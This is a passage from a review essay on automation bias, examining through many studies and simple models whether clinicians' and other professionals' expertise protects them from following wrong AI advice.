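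The formats are hard to compare, though, because radiologists in different groups faced different errors. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases in the step-by-step format, five in the short format and seven in the list. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant advantage.

These radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, yet when the LLM offered a single diagnosis and it was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time. Some would have made the same mistake alone, but because they typed their answers, they were less likely to match the LLM by chance than in a multiple-choice test. Spitzer and colleagues found that the benefits of each format were broadly similar for radiologists with under 12 years of experience and those with more, and for generalists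 and subspecialists. But they compared only overall accuracy, so the results don't show which groups were more likely to follow wrong advice.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Some LLM systems give doctors passages from textbooks and guidelines along with the answer. These passages can fail in the same way as the tumour rationale, even though they should be the easiest kind of reason to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians who worked in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw the LLM's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

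The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where a physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer 17 times, a harmful-switch rate of 35%. In the study by Küper and colleagues, the dermatologists saw only a numerical rating and had a harmful-switch rate of 14.4%. The tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to the sources, but in Chanda's experiment the physicians' view of the sources made a large difference.

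| Physician's decision | At least one source seemed to support the LLM | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer when the LLM was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer when the LLM was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians had good reason to be influenced by the sources. The LLM was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. However, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't contain the evidence needed to settle the question.

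The sources may not have caused all 15 of those switches. Physicians judged the sources after seeing the LLM's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to judge that the sources supported the LLM's. Chanda and colleagues did not experimentally vary the quality of the sources, and they acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise.

Only three of these physicians were still residents, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. Accuracy improved at every level of experience, but the researchers did not break down the 17 harmful switches by experience, so the less experienced physicians may have made a disproportionate share of them.

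### Physicians, students and the public

The contrast is much sharper when the novices have no medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 153 experienced primary care physicians and 623 lay people several kinds of AI explanation for images of skin conditions. They found that the physicians benefited from AI whether or not it was right. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

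LLM explanations had the largest effects on lay people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia (DBMI), reports that they raised lay accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If those figures apply equally to all cases, lay people gain overall only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 / (13 + 21)). The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

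Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's explanation for the difference. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. Two other findings fit this account. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and the people who deferred most to the AI were the ones who did worst without it.

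However, lay people only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder task of listing possible skin diseases. This difference in tasks could explain part of the contrast. The physicians may also have paid little attention to the explanations, since Zewe reports that LLM explanations improved their accuracy less than any other kind and that they did best with no explanation. The comparison with medical students is more useful because the students did the same task as the physicians. They deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than the physicians did, though Columbia DBMI gives no figures. Columbia DBMI also claims that resistance "scaled directly" with clinical experience, but a difference between students and experienced physicians doesn't show that each further year of practice helps.

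Physicians lost some of this protection and deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, particularly when the answer came with an LLM explanation. The physicians in Chanda's study always answered first, which may have helped them resist wrong advice.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use LLMs and judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted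 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Specialists scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each physician had received. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

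Those averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled physicians must have been right on about 2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 62% of the other three. Their accuracy on these other cases would then be about 29 percentage points lower than the other group's, twice the difference in the averages. No group worked without ChatGPT, so some of this gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from following wrong advice.

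The trial is weak evidence about whether expertise protects against wrong advice. Physicians needed only a basic medical degree and registration to take part, and Qazi and colleagues report no results by experience in their abstract. The physicians' training in AI didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped.

The largest effect comes from a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians judged written neurocritical-care cases. They made harmful decisions 49.4% of the time with deliberately misleading advice and 2.0% of the time with sound advice. These figures come from Hudes's summary in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, which gives no results by seniority.

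*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* compares levels of experience. Seven physicians at each of four levels, from doctors just past residency to consultants in blood diseases, diagnosed five cases. Without the LLM, the specialists did significantly better than the others, but the differences were no longer significant once everyone had seen its suggestions. With so few physicians and cases, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups had become equal. The comparison also combines right and wrong suggestions, so the juniors could have caught up by accepting good ones.

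Warnings about which suggestions to doubt may help physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT, whose advice was again deliberately flawed in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the assessments of three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

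## Does the pattern hold outside medicine?

The pattern holds only in part. Tutors and army cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public, but in one set of trials nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. The studies also differ in whether they compare people by profession, skill at the task or knowledge of how AI works, and someone can have one of these without the others.

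### Tutors judging praise

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. Under the study's guidelines, good praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so a plain "good job" fails. After a short lesson on these guidelines, participants judged sets of 20 responses, either alone or with GPT-4 labels marking each response right or wrong. Some labels came with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. In each set with AI, four of the 20 labels were wrong. The table shows how often participants misjudged those four responses.

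| What participants saw | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label, reasons and highlighting | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Chen and colleagues call these figures over-reliance, but the figures include errors people would have made without the AI. Both groups misjudged about half of these responses with no AI, so the increase from the first row is a better measure of the AI's influence. With a bare label, errors rose by 14 percentage points among tutors and 22 among non-tutors. If few people corrected a wrong first judgement, tutors lost about 30% of their right answers and non-tutors about 47%.

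The tutors followed wrong advice less often, but they were no better at the task. Working alone, they were right 69.6% of the time and the non-tutors 71.4%. They also didn't have decades of practice, since their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the non-tutors. They may have been more sceptical of the AI, as the senior dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues seemed to be. When the AI's bare label was right, tutors gave the wrong answer 20.6% of the time and non-tutors 13.4%. Because the AI was right on 80% of the responses, the more trusting non-tutors were more accurate overall.

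Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, and highlighting had no clear effect. With reasons alone, the tutors' lead shrank to about 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the reasons made tutors less sceptical. The lead was back at 12 points when participants saw reasons and highlighting together, and each person saw only four wrong labels per display, so the gap could easily vary by chance.

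### Knowing how the machine works

An overseer could also be an expert in AI and a beginner at the task. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults 11 questions on maths and logic and 11 on machine learning, the method behind most current AI. The participants then had to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judge which of two photographs showed more people. They answered some questions alone and others with suggestions from real image-recognition models. The researchers picked the questions so that half the suggestions were wrong.

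On the questions the models got wrong, unaided participants were right about 58% of the animals and 71% of the crowds. Participants who saw the models' wrong suggestions were right about only 22% and 35%. Unaided participants did almost equally well on the questions the models got right, so unusually hard images, which complicated the results for dermatologists, don't explain the harm here.

The 19 people who scored high in both maths and machine learning resisted wrong suggestions best. They did significantly better than three of the other four groups, but not significantly better than the 31 people with strong maths and middling machine-learning scores. All five groups performed about equally well without AI advice, so knowledge seems to have affected how much they deferred to it, not how well they could recognise a jaguar. Even the top group generally followed the wrong suggestions. But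 nobody earned more for a right answer, so participants had little reason to reject the suggestions.

Suresh and colleagues also offered short videos about each model's design, training data, accuracy and output. Watching them generally made people follow the model's suggestions more, including the wrong ones. For some of the wrong suggestions about animals, the video about output showed that the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities, which was a clear warning. People who were good at maths rejected these suggestions more often if they had watched that video, but people who were weak at maths rejected them less often.

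This makes sense, because the figures help only someone who can interpret them. But the change was statistically significant in just one of the five groups, and participants often chose whether to watch.

More of the low scorers in machine learning called themselves experts than did people in either higher-scoring band, so asking people how much they knew would not have identified the top group.

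### A curve, but a shallow one

Learning a little about AI could make people trust it more at first, and learning more could then make them careful. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this idea with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. They based it on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. Respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could change their answer.

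Each respondent had a score from 0 to 1 for AI background, which combined a quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. For a respondent with score $x$ who received AI advice, the researchers estimated the probability $p$ of switching as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.289x - 1.547x^2,$$

where $c$ stands for everything else in the model, such as age and country. At low scores the first term in $x$ dominates and switching rises. At higher scores the squared term takes over and switching falls. The peak is at $x = 1.289 / (2 \times 1.547) \approx 0.42$.

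Horowitz and Kahn report that the probability of switching is 20% for people with the least AI background, peaks at 25%, and drops to 16% for people with the most. The 16% appears to be the value at a score of 1, but the highest score anyone reached was 0.86, where the same equation gives about 19%. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so the falling side of the curve depends on a small minority. The data support a curve over a straight line, but by this estimate the best-informed respondents switched about as often as the least informed.

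These figures count every switch, whether it made the answer better or worse, so they don't measure automation bias directly. The appendix has a more useful result for people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore have helped them decide when to follow its advice, even though it had little effect on how often people switched overall.

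Skill at the task also mattered. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. But most people in this experiment had almost no skill at the task. The average respondent identified 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly, and guessing would give 2.5.

### Cadets and civilians

In the follow-up *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

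Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. The gap is probably wider as a share of the answers each group initially got right. Cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft and the public 52%. If each group was as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned roughly 11% of their right answers and the public 35%.

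However, members of the public scored 52%, when chance alone would give 50%, so they were mostly guessing, and someone who is guessing has no good reason to reject advice. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but a score on five practice aircraft is only a rough measure of skill and doesn't measure how hard each person tried.

The researchers think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. They all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were also students with no career experience identifying aircraft.

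Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These rates can't show whether cadets were better at spotting bad advice or just more stubborn, because they probably include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The totals match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Only about half of the advice was correct, so if every counted case were a real rejection, people would have rejected about 90% of the correct advice.

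Cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) as when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in general, but here the tested adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one.

### Wrong risk scores in live use

The answers in these experiments didn't affect any real aircraft or animals, but call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, make real decisions about which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from public records about the family. Some of the scores the workers saw were wrong because of a fault, discovered later, that gave the software wrong inputs, often zeros in place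 of real entries. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had decided.

Workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations in the first group and 15% in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

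Workers coped less well with scores that were too high. They clearly investigated fewer of the calls with inflated scores only in the highest band. The calls rated riskiest carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn one away. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with this label, and still investigated 57% of those labeled by mistake.

A call worker hears the allegation whatever the score, whereas a radiologist has to search for a cancer that the AI left unmarked. The workers could also check a family's history in the county's records, which were still correct when the software had read that history as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access mattered, and point out that the workers had learned to use the records before the score existed.

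This doesn't prove that workers recognised wrong scores. Workers who ignored the score and judged only the call and the records would produce much the same pattern. They didn't ignore the tool entirely, because the share of calls deserving the mandatory label that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced. But they then investigated such calls at about the same rate whatever score was on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The tool seems to have changed how they worked, perhaps by leading them to check the records more often, without making them depend on the score.

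The study doesn't compare senior with junior workers. The recalculated score is also only what the software would have predicted from the right inputs, which may differ from a child's actual risk. But the study is rare evidence of professionals working around an AI's errors in real decisions.

### Pilots with five ways to check

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Researchers programmed the alert system to announce an engine fire that didn't exist. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available.

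Some of this haste is defensible, because a real fire leaves little time and a large aircraft can fly with one engine off. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may also have played a part. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume he has missed something when the computer is actually wrong. The trials show that professional training doesn't prevent this error, but they had no novices for comparison, so they don't show whether training makes it less likely.

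Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits tended to "remember" warning signs that would normally accompany an event but had never appeared. An airline that asked its pilots afterwards whether they had checked could therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that shows a reliable check may help little. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks, which included keeping a marker on a moving target while watching several gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

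On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%, but this general doubt evidently didn't make them check the aid when it was wrong.

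Contrary evidence seems to help most when people come across it in the normal course of the job. Call workers have to hear the allegation to do their job, while the students had to take their attention off a moving target to read a gauge, and the pilots had to check five indicators during an apparent emergency. The cadets' task was closer to the call workers', because they had to study the aircraft and commit to an answer before they received the advice. These studies are very different, though, and none of them varied how easily people came across the evidence while keeping the task the same.

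Feeling responsible may also matter. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots feel accountable as part of the experiment, performance didn't change significantly. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable, in which case telling careless pilots that they will be held accountable may achieve little.

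Call workers' experience of working without the tool is harder to preserve. Anyone who joined the hotline after August 2016 learned to read the records with a score on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether these workers would do as well as earlier hires when the score is wrong.

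## Why would expertise reduce deference, and why does it sometimes fail?

Tutors, army cadets and senior dermatologists all abandoned fewer correct answers after wrong AI advice than their comparison groups did. One possible reason is that skilled people have less to gain from advice. That can't explain the tutors, who were no more accurate than the non-tutors, but considering what people could gain from advice shows how much deference would be sensible.

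### How much weight should advice get?

Suppose a reader's estimates have an error variance of $H$ and the AI's have an error variance of $A$. The error variance is the average squared error, and its square root, the standard error, is roughly the size of a typical error. If neither source leans high or low and their errors are independent, the most accurate combined estimate gives the advice a weight of

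$$w = \frac{H}{H+A} .$$

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that gives the same weight when the person knows nothing else about the likely answer.

If an AI estimates the percentage of tumour cells with a standard error of 5 points, a novice with a standard error of 10 points should give its advice a weight of 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. An expert with a standard error of 5 points should give it a weight of 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5. If both start from the right answer and the AI is off by 20 points, the advice moves the novice's estimate 16 points away from the truth and the expert's 10 points.

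The novice was still right to give the AI's advice more weight. Over many cases, doing so cuts the novice's standard error from 10 to about 4.5, while the expert's falls only from 5 to about 3.5. A novice's greater deference can therefore be sensible on average and still do more harm when the AI is wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that it is generally rational to move halfway towards independent, well-meant advice. By the formula, this is true only when the reader and the adviser are equally accurate. Research on advice finds that people give it an average weight of about 0.3, which would be right if their standard error were about two-thirds of their adviser's.

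### Where the formula breaks down

The formula gives every suggestion the same weight, but an AI's reliability varies from case to case. If its errors follow a normal distribution, an AI with a standard error of 5 should be off by 20 points or more in fewer than one case in 10,000. An error that large probably means something has gone wrong, and the reader should give the suggestion much less weight than usual.

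Experts can more easily notice when the AI is wrong because their own errors are smaller. Even when the AI was working normally, a novice would differ from it by at least 20 points in about one case in 14, and an expert in about one case in 200. A gap that large is therefore a much clearer warning to the expert. This fits the finding that advanced residents rejected wildly wrong cancer risks almost every time, while experienced radiologists did only somewhat better than juniors when the AI's suggestion was wrong by one category.

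People also misjudge their own accuracy. If the novice believed their standard error was 5, they would give the advice a weight of 0.5 and end up with a standard error of about 5.6 instead of 4.5.

Reviewers and the AI often use the same evidence, which can lead even an expert to give the advice too much weight. Suppose an expert averages four equally informative features of an image, and the AI uses just one of those four. The expert's standard error is 5 and the AI's is 10. The right weight for the advice is zero, because the expert has already used that feature. But an expert who treats the advice as independent will give it a weight of 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. This counts one feature twice and raises the expert's standard error to about 5.3. The expert will think their standard error has fallen to about 4.5, and so will be more confident but less accurate.

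Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. The loss in the example is small, but they show that such losses can exceed the benefit of using the AI. They cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse under some conditions. Experts are at particular risk because they already have more of the information that the AI provides. In the model, even someone who combines the two sources perfectly gains less from the AI as their own expertise grows, so a smaller mistake can wipe out the gain.

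### Trust against self-confidence

People reading scans may compare how much they trust the AI with how much they trust themselves. Lee and Moray developed this idea by studying people who ran industrial machinery. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation that Moray supervised, reports four experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could run parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers.

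A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's general leaning accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence alone would account for less. After a fault, trust adjusted gradually over several trials.

On this account, how much people defer depends on how much more they trust the AI than themselves, regardless of their actual skill. Specialists resist the AI's advice because they are confident, so an unsure specialist would be expected to defer as much as a novice. The novice mammogram readers fit this account well, since they trusted the AI far more than their own grading. The link between confidence and reliance among pathologists also supports it, but only weakly.

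Researchers could separate this account from the rational one by changing people's confidence but not their skill, for example by giving them flattering or discouraging feedback after a practice round. If deference changed, that would show that self-confidence matters in its own right. The plant's operators could watch what happened after each choice, but a radiologist may not learn for months whether the AI was right. If trust depends on seeing faults, a radiologist's trust could stay high long after the AI became unreliable.

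### Technology dominance

Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain when professionals such as auditors rely on software that gives expert advice. In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) describe reliance as depending on the user's expertise at the task, the complexity of the task, the user's familiarity with the software, and cognitive congruence, which is how closely the software's reasoning matches the way the user thinks an expert would reason.

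The theory predicts that among people with little or moderate experience, reliance falls as experience grows. Novices are at risk because they want the knowledge built into the software but know too little to judge whether its answers are reasonable. Among more experienced people, reliance rises with the complexity of the task, and on complex tasks it rises further if the software is familiar and seems to reason as they do. The theory therefore predicts that even specialists will rely on AI when a case is difficult enough.

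Sutton and colleagues cite evidence from several professions that expertise reduces deference. In one study of bankruptcy specialists, software advice made novices more biased, while experts used it to moderate their usual biases. In 5.2% of all cases in a diagnosis experiment by Goddard and colleagues, physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that was missing from the software's list. More experienced physicians did this less often.

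There is less evidence about experts than about novices. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that most of the experienced people in these studies would not generally count as experts. Familiarity has also been hard to test, because in the two experiments that tried to measure it alongside other parts of the theory, all participants rated their familiarity as high.

A better test would give specialists two AI systems that produce identical answers, only one of which reasons the way specialists do. If the specialists relied more on that system, but their ratings of trust and self-confidence were the same with both, cognitive congruence would explain something that Lee and Moray's account can't.

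### Checking the suggestion

An expert can resist wrong advice simply by being confident or generally sceptical, without noticing the error. Checking the advice against the evidence would be more useful, because it would also lead them to accept correct advice. For example, a neuroradiologist who recognises that a spot marked by the AI is a loop in a vessel has a specific reason to reject the mark.

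If this account is right, experts should reject bad advice more than good advice, whereas general scepticism would make them reject more of both. The advanced residents could clearly tell right risk estimates from wrong ones, but the dermatologists with more years of experience accepted slightly less advice of either kind. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants predicted students' performance with an AI's help. Those who knew more about the task were better at moving away from the AI's predictions.

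Experts don't always check advice, even when they can. Sutton and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which experts relied on a decision aid much less than novices did, but showed no sign of consulting the information it offered about its methods.

Researchers could test whether checking matters by taking the image away after the first judgement and only then showing the AI's suggestion. Readers could still be confident or sceptical, but they couldn't look at the image again. If the experts' advantage disappeared, it must have depended on a second look, whereas if it remained, the experts were relying on what they already believed about the case or the AI.

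### Complacency in experts

Being able to check a suggestion doesn't help someone whose attention is elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains much of automation bias as a problem of attention. Complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for their attention. They then check the system too rarely and miss its failures. Sutton and colleagues add that a system's good record makes this worse.

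Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. If they are right about attention, this is because training improves how people use the evidence they look at, but complacency stops them from looking. For example, the students who followed a flight aid against their gauges knew that the gauges were always right.

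Experts who show complacency may still be less complacent than novices. Even if instructions fail, a change to the screen might work, as the traffic-light ratings did for physicians who used ChatGPT.

It is also hard to tell when someone is checking too little. If an AI almost never misses anything, it may be sensible for a specialist to spend less time on unmarked images, and an occasional miss doesn't prove that the specialist was careless. Lee's operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, so low trust may protect people partly by keeping their attention on the system.

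Complacency should get worse when a second task competes for attention. Researchers could test this by having specialists read the same scans with and without AI, both in a quiet room and while answering phone calls about other patients. If specialists using AI missed the lesions it hadn't marked mainly during the calls, but specialists without AI found those lesions just as often in both settings, complacency would be the likely cause, because a lack of medical knowledge would cause about as many misses with or without the calls.

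### Cases that are hard for everyone

Experts may also fail to catch the AI's errors because those cases are hard for everyone. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 breast cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that both radiologists had reported as normal. When experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier images, they judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to further tests.

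Two AI models detected 83.0% and 79.8% of these missed cancers, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the cancers that Jiang and colleagues classed as truly detected by screening. The models were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer that two radiologists had already missed. The overlap is only partial, since both models still found about four-fifths of these cancers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the errors of clinicians and LLMs, calls the result "a partly shared blind spot".

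People and AI can share many errors even when they also often make different ones. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people judged the same items as the LLM Claude Sonnet, on topics such as deception and bias in AI systems. The committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and the committees were right on about 37% of those (12.7% of all items). If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the committees would have been right on 62.5% of the items Sonnet got wrong.

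The correlation between the errors of people and LLMs was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation between two LLMs, Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60. People were therefore a more independent check on an LLM than a second LLM was, but they were still much less accurate on the cases it got wrong than they were overall.

Hard cases can also lead a sensible expert to put too much weight on the AI. Suppose the expert's standard error doubles from 5 to 10 on a difficult image, while the AI's rises from 5 to 20. The expert senses the image is difficult but assumes the AI is as accurate as usual, so gives its advice a weight of 0.8. The correct weight is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. With a weight of 0.8, the expert's standard error is about 16, compared with 10 if they ignored the AI.

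*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that hospitals audit the errors of clinicians and AI on the same cases to see how much their blind spots overlap. If specialists misjudge the cases the AI gets wrong even without seeing its advice, the difficulty of those cases is enough to explain why they catch so few of its errors. If they judge those cases correctly alone but incorrectly with the AI's advice, the advice is causing their errors, though the difficulty of the cases may have made the specialists easier to sway.

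### Overconfidence and haste

Rosbach and colleagues list overconfidence among the proposed causes of automation bias, but it can also reduce deference to AI advice. A radiologist who is too sure of a first reading will reject the advice whether it is right or wrong.

Overconfidence leads to harmful switches only if readers are overconfident about something other than their first reading, such as their ability to catch the AI's mistakes. Novice auditors in a study that Sutton and colleagues cite thought they were better than their predecessors because the software made the work so easy. A specialist could make a similar mistake and read quickly, believing that any AI error would be obvious. Researchers could test this by asking readers to predict what share of the AI's errors they will catch. If the readers who overestimated themselves most also checked least, overconfidence would be a plausible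 cause.

Time pressure could also weaken an expert's resistance to wrong advice. In the tumour-cell experiment, a time limit increased reliance on the AI. Harmful switches were no more frequent under the limit, but they left the pathologists further from the true percentage than switches made without it. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it.

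Relying more on AI advice under time pressure can be reasonable. Suppose the expert and the AI each have a standard error of 5, so the best weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. If a short look raises the expert's standard error to 7, the best weight rises to 49 / (49 + 25), or about 0.66. The danger is that the expert also loses the chance to check whether the particular suggestion deserves that weight.

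Checking an image takes time, but being sceptical takes hardly any, so a time limit could help to show why experts resist wrong AI advice. If the gap between experts and novices shrank under a tight limit, the experts had probably been relying on careful checks. If the gap stayed the same, general scepticism or rapid recognition would be a more likely explanation.

### Stopping the search too early

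Even an expert with plenty of time may stop looking once the AI has given an answer. Sutton and colleagues describe an experiment by Seow in which people assessed a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and mistakes. Some used software that made them respond to each control on a fixed list. Others saw a similar list but could note strengths and weaknesses freely. The first group was much more likely to miss weaknesses the software hadn't prompted them to consider. The software seems to have changed what people looked for, but the participants were novices, so the experiment doesn't show that experts would make the same mistake.

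Shortened search resembles complacency in that both leave part of the evidence unexamined. But a person could stop searching too early on the very first case, with no other work to do and no long experience of a reliable AI. Eye movements can help separate shortened search from a mistake of judgement. The search failed if the reader's eyes never reached the missed tumour, whereas a reader who looked at it for a second or two and still called the image clear more likely saw it and misjudged it. The eye-tracking averages from experienced mammogram readers can't distinguish these two errors.

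### Losing the skill

All of these failures can affect someone whose expertise is intact. Sutton and colleagues also expect that experts who leave a task to software for long enough will lose some of their expertise and become as easy to mislead as novices. They cite a company that withdrew a tax-planning system a few years after introducing it. The employees who used to do the work could no longer do it themselves.

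That case involved software that took over the whole task. A radiologist who still reads every image, with AI marks on the screen, may lose skill more slowly or not at all. Regular tests without AI would show whether a specialist's own accuracy was falling over the years. If it was, lost skill would be a likely reason for missing more of the AI's errors. If accuracy held steady but the specialist more often changed correct answers to match wrong advice, the problem would lie in how they used the advice.

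## How reliably does seniority predict resistance, and which part of expertise matters?

Seniority only roughly predicts who will resist wrong AI advice. Senior clinicians tend to have more skill, more confidence and more experience of seeing how cases turned out, but many have hardly used AI. Most researchers have compared people by years of experience or rank. A few have looked separately at skill, familiarity with AI and the ability to learn from results, and their findings suggest that senior clinicians may be less protected against wrong advice than they might hope.

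### What the reviews found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who used AI. Expertise was the most frequently examined factor, covered in 34 of the 45. The table shows how experts compared with non-experts.

| What researchers measured | Studies | Result |
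|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the AI | 5 | Experts trusted it less or found it less helpful in 4, no relationship in 1 |
| Whether clinicians followed the AI | 10 | Experts followed it less in 5, no clear relationship in 5 |
| Improvement in performance with AI | 17 | Non-experts improved more in 6, experts in 2, both about equally in 9 |

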